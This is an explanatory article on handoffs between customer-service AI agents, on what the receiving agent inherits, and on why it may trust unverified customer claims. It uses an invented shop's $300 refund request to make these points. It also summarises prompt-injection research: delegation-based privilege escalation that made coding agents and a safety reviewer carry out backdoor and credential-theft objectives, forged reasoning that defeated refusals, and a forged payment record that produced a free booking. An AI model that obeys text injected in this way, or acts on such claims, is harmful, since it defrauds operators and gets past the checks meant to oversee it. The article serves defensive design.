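# Handoffs between customer-service AI agents, and how much the receiving agent should be allowed to do

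## What is a handoff, and why do companies split customer service between agents?

In customer-service software built on large language models, a handoff is the transfer of a live conversation from one AI agent to another, which then answers the customer itself. Usually, a triage agent works out what the customer wants and routes her to a specialist agent that can act in one part of the business, such as refunds or account details. The specialist that takes over is called the receiving agent. The customer may see only a message that a specialist is joining the chat, but she is now dealing with a program that can do things the first one could not.

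### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own it can only write. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as having three components: a model, the tools it can use to look things up or take action, and instructions. The instructions usually sit in a system prompt, which is text that the company's developers write and the software places before every conversation. In *OpenAI Agents SDK*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes an agent more briefly as a model configured with a system prompt and access to specific tools. Two agents in one chat may therefore be the same model with different prompts and tools.

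The model receives the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, lists five roles. Text from the customer has the role "user", text from the model "assistant", and the output of other programs "tool". Instructions from the business using the model have the role "developer", though most people still call them the system prompt. OpenAI reserves the "system" role for itself. The roles are also ranked, so developer instructions override a user's, and assistant and tool messages have no authority of their own. OpenAI trains its models to follow this ranking but acknowledges that they do not yet fully adhere to the *Model Spec*.

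A message's role records how the application labeled the text, but it doesn't prove who wrote it. Developers can send "assistant" messages that no model wrote, and they also use the "user" role for any other data they want to give the model.

The model acts through tool calls. In each call, it writes a message to a tool, naming a function and giving the values it needs, such as an order number. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the conversation as a tool message. The model then runs again with the result in view, and this repeats until it ends its turn. Only the software accesses the order database directly, and some of the actions it carries out are hard to undo.

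All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can process at once. The model has no other memory of the customer, so an agent can use only the information about her that the software has put into that window. After a handoff, the receiving agent's information about the earlier conversation is inherited context, which can be a transcript, a summary or some stored fields that were there before it took over.

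### Handing over, or asking for help

Another option for developers is the "agent as tool", in which a manager agent keeps the conversation and calls the specialist much as it would call an order lookup. The manager gets a result back and writes the reply itself. In OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs*, the first design choice is which agent owns the final answer to the user. The specialist owns it in a handoff, while the manager owns it when agents are used as tools.

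The two patterns also differ in what the specialist sees. Microsoft, whose Agent Framework is a code library for building such systems, says the receiving agent in a handoff has the full context of what has happened so far. In OpenAI's library, the receiving agent also sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer installs a filter, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs*. A manager may instead give its helper only the relevant part.

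Suppose a customer asks why a refund is late. A manager agent could send a billing agent one question about one order number and relay the answer, so the billing agent would never see the customer's own words. After a handoff, the billing agent would have the whole chat in its context window, and the customer could argue with it directly. The manager pattern does not fully isolate the billing agent, because a manager can copy a customer's claims into its question, but it gives developers a single point where they can control what the billing agent receives.

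A support team might choose handoffs because a simple router, which sends each request to a specialist and stops there, works only when the specialist can finish in one pass (Microsoft, 2026). It fails when the specialist has a follow-up question for the user or finds halfway through that the request belongs elsewhere, as often happens in support conversations. In the sample chat in Microsoft's documentation, the refund agent's first message ends by asking the customer for photos of the damaged goods. A manager could relay such questions, but the specialist might as well ask them directly.

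The transfer is one-way. The triage agent does not wait for control to return, and the customer can go back to it only if the developers have given the specialist a handoff back to the triage agent.

### Reasons to split, and reasons to wait

A company could give a single agent every tool and every rule. OpenAI advises developers to split the work between agents only when the next branch of it needs different instructions, tools or policy.

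When one agent handles all of customer service, its prompt fills up with conditions, such as a shorter return period for one product or a different rule for one country. The prompt becomes hard to maintain, and the model starts to miss things. A separate refund agent needs only the refund rules. Tools can also cause problems, more because they overlap than because there are many of them. OpenAI reports that some teams run more than 15 distinct, well-defined tools on one agent, while others struggle with fewer than 10 similar ones. Splitting the work can also save money, since a small, fast model can sort requests while a more capable one decides on refunds.

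Separate policies let a company treat one branch more strictly than another. In Microsoft's framework, a developer can require a person to approve every refund but not order lookups. The developer can also restrict which agents may hand off to which. In one example from the documentation, only the returns agent can send a customer to the refund agent, so the triage agent has to send refund requests to the returns agent first.

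However, OpenAI generally advises developers to "Start with one agent whenever you can." It recommends adding specialists only if they materially improve the isolation of tools or policies, the clarity of prompts, or the legibility of traces, which are the logs of what each agent did. Splitting too early creates more prompts, more traces and more points that need approval, without necessarily making anything work better. For many cases, OpenAI's longer guide suggests using one base prompt with slots for the policy that applies. This advice is a rule of thumb based on OpenAI's experience with customers, and the company offers no measurements to support it. It is somewhat more credible because it encourages customers to use less of a feature that OpenAI offers.

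Isolating agents from one another improves security up to a point. An agent without a refund tool cannot issue a refund, whatever a customer writes to it. But if she asks for a refund, the triage agent can pass her to an agent that does have the tool. What she can get from the whole chain therefore depends on how the receiving agent treats what the triage agent passes to it.

### One customer, two requests

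A small invented shop makes this concrete. A customer has an order that cost $80 and arrived 12 days ago. The shop's policy allows a full refund within 30 days. Three agents run the support chat:

| Agent | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Triage agent | Read the status of an order |
| Refund agent | `issue_refund(order, amount)` |
| Account agent | `change_email(account, address)` |

The customer says that "the previous agent" has verified her identity and approved a $300 refund. She also asks for a new email address on the account.

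The triage agent could not have done either of the things she describes, because its one tool doesn't let it check an identity or approve a payment. Her statement is a claim, meaning something that a customer or a model has said and that no system of record has confirmed. The $80 order price becomes a verified fact once trusted software (not a model) has checked it against the order database. In a chat transcript, the claim and the verified fact can look alike.

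### Who is she, and what may she have?

Her claim combines authentication, which establishes who someone is, with authorisation, which determines what that person may do. Security engineers treat the two separately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets standards for both. In NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity, a person authenticates by showing that they possess and control something bound to the account, such as a password or a phone, which proves that they are the account's holder. Until then, they are only a "claimant". Authorisation is the decision to grant access, which software typically makes using the information it has about the person.

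The refund depends mostly on authorisation. Even if the customer proves beyond doubt that the account is hers, she may get back only the $80 she paid, because the policy gives no basis for refunding the other $220. The email change depends on whether this person is the account's true owner, who may change the address to whatever she likes. A stranger who gets the change through will probably receive the next password-reset link and be able to take over the account.

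Both questions also arise for the agents themselves, which hold their own permissions. NIST (2026) has published a concept paper on a possible project to apply identity and authorisation standards to AI agents, and has asked for comments. In a post that draws on the replies, NIST says that many of the difficulties have troubled identity systems for decades. The one that matters most for handoffs has been known since 1988 as the confused deputy problem, in which a program is led to misuse its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

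### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own powers for someone who lacks them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the account "a nearly true story".

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also wanted the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language. The statistics file was in SYSX, so they gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging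 output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the file, so the billing information was lost.

Hardy then considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but that was not the only sensitive file in SYSX. He traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of just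 its name.

He also points out that the code for debugging output was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler its licence. Similarly, a support bot's prompt can be harmless while the bot can only look up orders, then become a risk when the bot gets `issue_refund`, even though the prompt hasn't changed.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines a confused deputy by four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. Gallo allows privileges to include what a person is entitled to cause as well as what she can do directly. Otherwise every refund a customer requests would fit the definition, since no customer can call `issue_refund` herself. Our customer is entitled to cause a refund of $80, so an agent that pays it is doing its job, but an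 agent that pays her $300 on her word is a confused deputy.

Language models make the confused deputy problem harder to fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, discusses prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. He argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a model is "inherently confusable" because it draws no internal line between instructions and data. Tymshare's compiler received the file name as a file name, whereas a refund agent receives the shop's rules and the customer's story as one run of tokens. David C expects that designers can reduce the risk and its consequences but never remove the risk, and he adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor place for a language model.

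### The customer as a possible fraudster

His main example of prompt injection is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, and a recruiter's model follows it. The recruiter is the user, and the attacker is an outsider whose text the model processes. In customer service, the user and the attacker can be the same person, because the customer the service exists to help might also be trying to defraud it. Her rights cover only her own orders, her own account and whatever sums the policy allows.

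OpenAI notes that users' goals may not align with the developer's, and its example of an outside application is a support chatbot for an online shop. OpenAI's practical guide describes refund approval as a good use for an agent because it calls for judgement about exceptions. The sample input in the guide's diagram of safety checks is an attempt to talk the system into a $1,000 refund, and the guide lists large refunds among the actions that a person should oversee until the agent has proved reliable.

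A shop cannot treat every unsupported claim as a lie, either. The customer with the $80 order may have honestly mistaken a polite phrase from the triage agent for an approval, or a member of staff may have promised her $300 on the phone last week. She may also be a thief who has never owned the account. Her message could be word for word the same in all of these cases, so the refund agent could not tell them apart by its wording.

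## What happens, step by step, when one agent hands a customer to another?

OpenAI's Agents SDK, an open-source library for building agents, treats a handoff as a special kind of tool call. For each agent that the triage agent may hand over to, the library adds one tool to the triage agent's list. If a shop names its specialist "Refund Agent", the tool is `transfer_to_refund_agent`, and the developers can add a short description hinting when to use it. The model starts a handoff by writing a call to this tool, just as it would to look up an order.

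### One message from start to finish

According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the part of the library called the runner carries out the model's tool calls and then calls the model again. If the model called a handoff, the runner first switches to the new agent and updates the input, so the next call uses that agent's instructions. The run ends when the model writes an answer without calling any tools.

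The shop's customer, with her $80 order, her claim about a $300 refund and her request for a new email address, might set off these steps:

1. The shop's application adds her message to the conversation with the role "user" and starts a run with the triage agent.
2. The triage agent's model calls the order lookup. The runner adds the result, which gives a price of $80 and a delivery date 12 days ago.
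3. The triage agent's model calls `transfer_to_refund_agent`.
4. The runner runs any code that the developers have attached to the handoff, then adds a tool message with the name of the new agent.
5. The refund agent becomes the current agent. Its instructions and tools replace the triage agent's, and the messages stay.
6. The refund agent's model runs for the first time. It may reply to the customer or call `issue_refund` straight away.

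The tool message in step 4 contains only the receiving agent's name, and the handoff call has no arguments unless the developers have specified some. The refund agent therefore has to work out from the conversation what the triage agent learned and why it passed the customer on.

All six steps happen in one run, which OpenAI treats as a single turn in the chat. In OpenAI's example, the first agent hands over to a second, which runs more tools before the user gets an answer. A refund could therefore go out before the customer sends a second message.

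### What the developers can set before the transfer

Developers can adjust a handoff with several settings, some of which do less than their names suggest.

`is_enabled` controls whether the model can start the handoff. It can be true, false or a function that returns either one during the conversation. When the result is false, the library hides the handoff tool from the model, according to OpenAI's reference pages. A shop could use this to offer `transfer_to_refund_agent` only after its website has recorded a login. But the setting doesn't limit what the refund agent can do once it has the conversation. It also applies to only one handoff, so if the account agent can hand over to the refund agent too, that handoff needs its own condition.

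`input_type` makes the model fill in a small form when it calls the handoff. OpenAI suggests it for details such as a reason, language, priority or summary. In one example, the triage agent sends a customer to the refund agent with "duplicate charge" as the reason and a high priority. The library raises an error if the form doesn't have the right fields and types of value, but it can't check whether the values are true. If the shop added a yes-or-no field called `identity_verified`, the triage agent's model could enter "yes" after reading what the customer wrote, and the form would pass this check even if nobody had verified anything.

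The library passes the form to the developers' own code, which can log or save it. The form doesn't affect where the customer goes. The refund agent still receives the earlier messages, including the handoff call, so its model can read the form there too.

The `on_handoff` function runs at the moment of transfer and receives the form, if there is one. OpenAI suggests using it to start fetching data that the next agent will need. The library runs the function, ignores anything it returns, and then transfers the customer to the agent that the developers originally named. So `on_handoff` can prepare data or write a log entry, but it can't redirect the customer. An error inside it would stop the transfer, so a developer could also use it as a crude way to block transfers.

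### What the receiving agent reads

To change the conversation that the refund agent inherits, the developers need an `input_filter`, a function that receives the conversation at the handoff and returns an edited version. The library gives it the history in three parts: what came before the current run, what the agents produced earlier in the run, and what the triage agent produced in the turn that ended in the handoff. The filter can change or remove any of it. The developers can also set a single filter for all handoffs in a run, but a filter on a particular handoff takes precedence.

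OpenAI supplies a few ready-made filters, including `remove_all_tools`, which removes tool calls and their results from the history. OpenAI's example applies it before a handoff to an agent that answers common questions and has little use for old lookups. The filter would suit the refund agent badly, because it would delete the order lookup, with the $80 price from the shop's own database, but keep the customer's sentence about $300. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* records a fix in version 0.13.0, from March 2026, for a fault that had left some tool items and some of the model's stored reasoning in the history.

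How well a filter works also depends on where the application keeps the conversation between messages. With OpenAI, the application can keep the messages and resend them all each time, a "session" can save and reload them automatically, or OpenAI's servers can store them. The April 2026 version of OpenAI's *Run Config* warns that conversations stored on OpenAI's servers do not support handoff filters.

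When the application uses sessions, items that a filter removes from the refund agent's input can remain in the saved history, which the library reloads at the start of each run. If the customer writes again and the application starts the new run with the refund agent, there is no handoff, so the filter doesn't run and the agent will probably receive the removed items. A developer who wants to keep them out for longer can use `call_model_input_filter`, which edits the input just before every call to the model.

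### Nested history and its changing default

When a developer turns on nested history, the library combines everything before the handoff into one message with the role "assistant" and puts markers around it. OpenAI calls this message a summary, but ordinary code, not a model, builds it from the earlier messages and keeps their content. The customer's words move from messages with the role "user" into one with the role used for the model's own text, which can lead the refund agent to give them more weight. If another handoff follows in the same run, the library adds the new turns to the same block. An `input_filter` overrides nesting, so a team that already has a filter sees no change.

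OpenAI turned nested history on by default in version 0.6.0 of the Python library, released on 18 November 2025. In the release notes, OpenAI said that it had evaluated the new behaviour and thought it worked better, but it recommended that developers test their own agents before upgrading. It turned nesting off again in version 0.7.0, released on 23 January 2026. In the April 2026 documentation, OpenAI describes nesting as an "opt-in beta" that is off by default while the company stabilises it, and the setting is `False` in the source code in OpenAI's *Run Config*.

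If a shop had installed each new version during those months, what its refund agent read would have changed twice, without the shop editing any of its own code. The default could change again, since OpenAI releases new versions several times in most months (OpenAI, 2026). Developers can avoid this uncertainty by setting the option themselves.

In version 0.6.0, the first line of the folded message described it as the conversation "between the user and the previous agent". The shop's customer also used "the previous agent" for whoever had supposedly approved her $300. With nesting on, the refund agent would receive a single message with that phrase first in the library's text and then in the customer's.

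### What other platforms pass on

Sending the whole conversation is common. OpenAI's TypeScript library also does so by default and has its own version of `remove_all_tools`. Microsoft's Agent Framework gives the receiving agent the full context too. This is convenient because the specialist can continue a half-finished request without asking the customer to repeat herself.

Vapi, a platform for voice agents, lets developers pass on either all the messages or only a set number of the most recent ones. Passing on only recent messages shortens the input, but it selects them by position rather than by who wrote them. Depending on how long the customer had been chatting, the last few messages might include her claim and leave out the order lookup, or the other way round.

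| Library or platform | What the receiving agent gets | Ways to change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK for Python, version 0.6 | By default, the earlier conversation folded into one assistant message | Filter, or nesting off |
| OpenAI Agents SDK for Python, version 0.7 to at least April 2026 | By default, the earlier conversation as separate messages | Filter, or nesting on |
| OpenAI Agents SDK for TypeScript | By default, the whole conversation | Filter |
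| Microsoft Agent Framework | The full context so far | The workflow's design |
| Vapi | All messages or the most recent ones, as the developer chooses | Context setting on the handoff |

Platforms also differ in how they choose the receiving agent. In OpenAI's library, developers usually register one handoff for each specialist and let the model choose among them, so the customer's wording influences which agent she reaches. A developer who wants code to make the choice has to write a custom handoff. Vapi can send details such as the customer's intent or area code to the company's server during the conversation and request a destination. The server can then apply a fixed rule, but if a model worked out the intent, the customer's wording still has some influence on the choice.

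### Application state and the airline example

The agents in a run also share application state, which consists of values that the company's code keeps during the conversation, such as a customer number or whether the customer has logged in. OpenAI advises developers to keep these values in a `context` object rather than in the form that the model fills in at the handoff. Tools and `on_handoff` functions can read and change this object. The model can't read it directly, because the library sends the model only the agent's instructions, a list of input items, and descriptions of the agent's tools. A value reaches the model only if the developers' code copies it into one of these.

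So the refund agent's model might have no information about a login that the application has recorded, while the agent's tools could check the login without involving the model. This makes the state a useful place for verified facts, but it can also hold unverified claims, as in OpenAI's airline example. The example's code appears in *Airline Customer Service Agent*, a tutorial from AgentOps, which offers monitoring software for agents.

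The example has a triage agent, an agent for common questions and a seat-booking agent. Their shared state has four fields, all empty at first: passenger name, confirmation number, seat number and flight number.

The seat-booking agent's instructions are to ask the customer for a confirmation number and the seat she wants, then call a tool named `update_seat`. The customer types a number, the model copies it into the tool call, and the tool stores it in the state. The tool then reports that it has updated the seat, without ever looking for a booking with that number.

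When the triage agent hands over to the seat-booking agent, an `on_handoff` function generates a flight number by putting "FLT-" in front of a random number between 100 and 999, then stores it in the state. `update_seat` checks that the state contains a flight number before it reports success. The random flight number passes this check, although it has nothing to do with the passenger's flight.

This is a demonstration with no customer login or booking system. The passenger's name stays empty throughout, and the program is not evidence of how a real airline works. Its shortcuts are reasonable in sample code because they let a reader run the program without access to an airline's database. They would matter if a team connected `update_seat` to real bookings and changed nothing else. The state would then contain a confirmation number that is only a claim and a flight number that is made up,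 in the same kind of fields that would hold verified facts. Ordinary software wrote both values into the state without checking either against a system of record.

### Which guardrails run after a handoff

A guardrail is a check, often another model, that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. The main example in OpenAI's *Guardrails* is a support agent that runs on an expensive model. A cheaper model reads the customer's request and stops the run if it is for help with maths homework.

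Developers attach input and output guardrails to particular agents, but the library doesn't run them every time those agents run. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, because OpenAI intends them for user input. Output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI's newer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, gives the same rules.

Suppose the shop's developers write an input guardrail to catch false claims of approval and attach it to the refund agent. When the customer's first message leads to a handoff, the guardrail doesn't run, because the triage agent is first in the chain. The refund agent then reads her claim and can act on it.

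Each later message starts a new run and a new chain. The airline example records which agent was last active and starts the next run with that agent. If the shop's application does the same, the refund agent is first in the chain when the customer writes again, so its input guardrails run and the triage agent's do not. A team that put all its screening on the triage agent, assuming every customer must pass through it, would leave the customer's later messages to the refund agent unscreened.

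| Check | On the message that leads to the handoff | On her next message |
|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail on the triage agent | Runs | Does not run |
| Input guardrail on the refund agent | Does not run | Runs |
| Input guardrail for the whole run | Runs | Runs |
| Output guardrail on the refund agent | Runs after the refund agent finishes | Runs after the refund agent finishes |
| Tool guardrail on `issue_refund` | Runs at every call | Runs at every call |

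The table assumes that the refund agent gives the final answer both times. It also includes an input guardrail that developers set for a whole run rather than for one agent. This closes the gap between messages if the application uses it every time, but the guardrail checks only the input that started the run. It doesn't check what the triage agent adds before the handoff, such as a sentence that repeats the customer's claim as if it were settled.

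Guardrails can also act too late. By default, an input guardrail runs at the same time as the agent, so that the customer doesn't have to wait for it. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time the guardrail stops it. Developers can make the guardrail finish first, but this slows the reply. Output guardrails always run after the agent has finished. One could stop the refund agent from telling the customer about a $300 refund, but the refund would already have been made.

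What a guardrail looks for also matters. VentureBeat's *OpenAI open sourced a new customer service agent framework* describes another airline demo released by OpenAI, this one with two guardrails. One blocks irrelevant requests, such as a request for poetry, and the other blocks attempts at prompt injection, such as a request to reveal the system's instructions. The shop's customer would probably get past both, because she is asking about her own order and isn't trying to extract the system's instructions. Neither guardrail is meant to check whether a customer's story is true.

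Developers can attach tool guardrails to a function such as `issue_refund`, and these run before and after each call, whichever agent makes it. A tool guardrail can block the call or replace its result. It doesn't cover the handoff call itself, which the library processes separately, or tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search. OpenAI recommends tool guardrails for workflows with handoffs and tells developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. The library can also pause a tool call until a person approves it, including after a handoff. But developers have to add these protections themselves. If they add neither, the library will run `issue_refund` for whatever amount the model writes, and only the code behind the tool can block the refund.

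### What the refund agent now has in front of it

Suppose the shop uses OpenAI's Python library with the defaults of April 2026, no filter and no form at the handoff. When the refund agent's model runs for the first time, its input contains the following:

| Part of the input | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Instructions, including the 30-day refund policy | The shop's developers |
| A description of `issue_refund(order, amount)` | The shop's developers |
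| The statement that "the previous agent" verified her identity and approved $300, and the request for a new email address | The customer |
| An order lookup that shows a price of $80 and delivery 12 days ago | The shop's database, for an order number that the customer supplied |
| Anything the triage agent wrote to her | The triage agent's model |
| The handoff call and the name of the receiving agent | The triage agent's model and the runner |

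The refund agent can't change the email address, because it has no tool for that. If the developers have given it a handoff to the account agent, it can pass the customer on. The account agent would then receive everything in the conversation so far, plus whatever the refund agent had written or done.

The order lookup is the only part of the conversation that comes from a system of record. It confirms that an $80 order exists, but not that the order belongs to the person in the chat, unless the lookup tool also checked who was asking. If the application tracks whether she has logged in, that information is in the shared state, and it reaches the model only if the developers have arranged for that.

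The handoff also changes what "the previous agent" appears to mean. The customer wrote the phrase to the first agent in the chat, so it could only refer to someone outside this conversation. The refund agent reads it after the handoff and could take it to mean the triage agent. The triage agent's instructions and tool list would have shown that it could not have done what the customer describes, but the refund agent doesn't have them because the runner replaced them in step 5.

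## Why does the receiving agent believe what it inherits?

To "believe" a statement here means to act as though a system of record had confirmed it. The refund agent has to do this with most of what it inherits, because rechecking every line of the earlier conversation would save no time. But the customer wrote part of that conversation, and her claim about the $300 refund can be mistaken for a verified fact in five places: the refund agent's own model, the triage agent's summary, the software that assembles the context, the server that receives the history, or a stored field. Fixing the mistake in one place usually doesn't prevent it in the others.

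### One stream of text with weak labels

A model receives role labels and messages together as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how much the labels affect a model's internal record of who is speaking.

Researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels: system, user, assistant, tool, and the private reasoning that some models write before they answer. Then they trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels.

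Next, they ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning, and with no labels it scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside a user label, the writing style outweighed the label, and the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

This confusion also predicted whether an agent would leak private data. In 1,000 attempts to make one do so, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. In another experiment, the researchers attached forged reasoning to harmful requests, and about 60% of these attacks worked on models that almost never complied with the requests alone. When they rewrote the forgeries in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications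 worked about as often as plausible ones.

In the shop, the refund agent could therefore give a sentence that reads like a support agent's case note some of the trust it would give a real one, even in a message with the role "user". But it could also correctly identify the customer as the speaker and still believe her, because she gives a specific amount and a plausible history, and nothing else in the transcript confirms or contradicts an approval. Better role labels would help the agent recognize who is speaking, but not whether her claim is true.

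### A summary that loses "she says"

Suppose the shop's triage agent writes a short summary for the refund agent. It could write, "Customer says an earlier agent verified her identity and approved $300. Order price $80." Or it could write, "Identity verified, $300 refund approved, order price $80." The second version is shorter and reads like a better case note, but it makes the customer's two claims look as factual as the order price.

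*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) treats everything that enters an agent's context as an input with its own provenance, including text the agent generated itself. One input can have several sources. The triage agent wrote the summary using information from the customer and the order database. The refund agent would need to know the source of each part, but the summary identifies only the triage agent.

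The role label is accurate here because a model wrote the summary, so the summary would mislead even a refund agent that read every label perfectly. If the developers pass on only the summary, the refund agent can't compare it with what the customer wrote. If they also pass on the transcript, the agent sees the approval twice, once from the customer and once apparently from another agent, and could take the repetition as confirmation.

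This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The triage agent could reply to the customer, "I'll connect you with someone about your approved refund," simply to be polite. The transcript would then contain a message from the shop's own agent that mentions an approved refund, and the customer could quote it truthfully. Siu and colleagues note that a violation at one step corrupts the context for later steps. Here, every later agent would start from the triage agent's wording.

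### Software that moves text into a more trusted role

A harness is the software around a model that assembles its input and runs its tools. OpenAI's runner is part of one. When a harness carries text from one model call into another, it has to assign the text a role. Two papers from 2026 show that harnesses often assign a more trusted role than the text originally had.

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this instruction privilege escalation. The paper ranks tool output lowest, user messages next, and anything above ordinary user messages, such as a system prompt, highest. Content's origin level is the level at which it first entered the agent, and escalation occurs when the harness later presents the same content at a higher level. The model could then follow the ranking exactly and still obey the wrong person, because the content is labelled with the wrong level.

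The researchers tested six coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The attacker controlled some files in a code repository. The main agent read those files with a tool, so their contents entered at the tool level. When it then delegated a job to a subagent, a helper with a fresh context, the harness delivered the job as a user message, though no user had written it. In one comparison on Codex, the main agent refused to start a server with an obvious backdoor when it found the request in a file, but a subagent running the same model started the server after the job was delegated.

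Codex also has an optional reviewer, a separate model that reads the context before a risky action and judges whether the user authorised it. The reviewer rated the server as high risk but let it start because "the user explicitly approved this exact action," although the user had approved no such thing.

The full test had 13 harmful objectives, such as stealing a credential or deleting a database, with up to ten attempts at each. For comparison, the researchers first tried three older types of attack that left the text at the tool level, and then tried delegation.

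| Coding agent | Objectives reached by the older attacks, out of 13 | Objectives reached through delegation, out of 13 | Share of delegation attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 | 13 | 32% |
| Codex | 0 | 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 3 to 7 | 13 | 62% |
| Qwen Code | 0 or 1 | 13 | 62% |
| Kimi | 0 | 13 | 65% |
| OpenCode | 0 or 1 | 13 | 72% |

These figures are for agents that could act without review. Three of the six agents offered an automatic reviewer, and with it on, the attack still reached all 13 objectives on those three. Across all the tests, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average once the text had moved up to the user level.

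He and colleagues also inserted text into a subagent's system prompt. When that prompt described the harmful behaviour openly, the attack achieved 55 of 117 objectives, and Claude Code refused every time. When the harmful code was in a separate file, the attack achieved all 117, and 80% of attempts succeeded on average.

The forged reasoning from Ye and colleagues, one of the older attacks, reached 4 of the 13 objectives on Gemini CLI and none on the other five agents, a much weaker result than the original one. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist known attacks by recognising the pattern, without having learned to track who is speaking. The results from He and colleagues fit that view, since a short delegated command contains no pattern to recognise. However, delegation also removed the surrounding file, whose contents might have made the subagent suspicious, so the experiment doesn't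 fully separate the effect of the new role from that of the missing context.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined 12 harnesses, mostly for coding but also for general assistants such as OpenClaw. They describe each source of context by its content, its role and its scope, meaning how long it lasts and how widely it applies. They define two kinds of escalation:

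- Message-role escalation, in which an attacker's text gets from a source with a less trusted role into one with a more trusted role.
- Cross-scope escalation, in which the text gets into a source that lasts longer or applies more widely. For example, it might move from one session into a file that the agent loads every time it works on a project.

The researchers built a tool that uses a language model to search a harness's code for sources of context, then plants a random string in each source and looks for it in what the harness sends to the model. It confirmed 282 sources, 65% of which entered the context in the system role. Codex and Claude Code loaded a project's notes file as a user message, while six other harnesses gave it the system role.

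The tool then listed 1,761 paths by which text could move upward and tested each one in two runs. In the first run, the agent read a harmless instruction in the lower source that told it to copy some text into the higher one. The tool then deleted the original and gave the agent an unrelated task in the second run. With GPT-5.5, the copied instruction reached the agent's context on 1,315 paths, and the agent followed it on 1,034, about 59% of the total. This is a percentage of paths through the software, so it isn't a success rate for real attacks. The figure is probably higher because a model has little reason to refuse a harmless instruction, but the researchers consider 1,034 a lower bound on the number of usable paths because a person could write more persuasive instructions than their tool did.

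Neither paper tested customer service, and their attack success rates don't apply to it. The attackers in both papers were outsiders whose text reached the agent through files, web pages or add-ons, and many of the agents could run commands on a computer. The shop's customer already writes in the user role, so she would gain nothing if her text moved from tool level to user level. A handoff that passes the transcript as separate messages keeps her words in that role.

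The mechanism does carry over if the shop's software copies text from one place to another. If the developers insert the triage agent's summary into the refund agent's system prompt, her claim moves from the user's level of authority to the developer's. If they also save the summary to her customer profile and load it into every later chat, the claim outlasts the conversation, much as in cross-scope escalation. A second model that checks whether someone approved each large refund could make the same mistake as the Codex reviewer if the shop gives it only this same context.

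OpenAI's nested history is an exception to this pattern because it puts the customer's words in an assistant message, and the assistant role ranks below the user role. This is a demotion by Li and colleagues' definition, yet the refund agent may trust the words more in an assistant message. An agent can therefore treat a role as a reliable source of facts even when that role has little authority to give instructions.

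### A history that comes from the customer's device

An application could store the conversation in the customer's browser or phone app, which would send it back to the server with every new message. The customer could then change the conversation before it reaches the server. If the server accepts it without checking it against its own copy, the customer controls the record of what the agents told her and what the tools returned.

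The role labels would then be wrong from the start. A made-up approval could arrive as an assistant message, and the model could not distinguish it from a real one, even if it read the labels correctly.

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), published in July by the internet security company Akamai, demonstrates what can happen once a false record is in the context. It describes a fictional travel agent whose instructions allowed it to confirm a booking only with a successful payment on record. The agent's model took a payment record in the conversation as proof, though nobody had paid, and asked the booking system for a ticket. The booking system couldn't check the transaction number it received against any real payment, but it confirmed the booking anyway.

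The false record in this demonstration came in through the chat window, so the demonstration shows a model failing to distinguish who wrote what, as well as what an attacker could achieve by altering the history. Keeping the history on the server would stop customers from editing it but wouldn't have stopped this attack. The evidence is also limited because Amit describes one constructed scenario and gives no success rate, and Akamai sells a product that it says detects such attacks.

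The flaw is easy to reproduce in the shop. Suppose the refund agent's instructions allow a refund above the order price only when an approval is on record. If the only record the agent can check is the conversation, the customer can add to it by typing. Amit concludes that the booking system should have checked the payment itself.

### A "verified: yes" field that a model filled in

A yes-or-no field, unlike a summary, has no room to add that the customer "says" something is true. A stored `identity_verified: yes` looks the same whether the login system set it after the customer entered a one-time code or the triage agent's model filled it in on her word. If the developers copied that value into the account agent's prompt, the sentence the agent read would also be the same in both cases.

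A false field can also defeat a check in ordinary code. Developers might sensibly make `change_email` refuse every request unless `identity_verified` is "yes". Nothing the customer types can affect that check directly, because it is fixed code that never reads the chat. But if a model filled in the field, the code only checks what the model wrote, so a stranger who persuaded the triage agent to write "yes" would pass.

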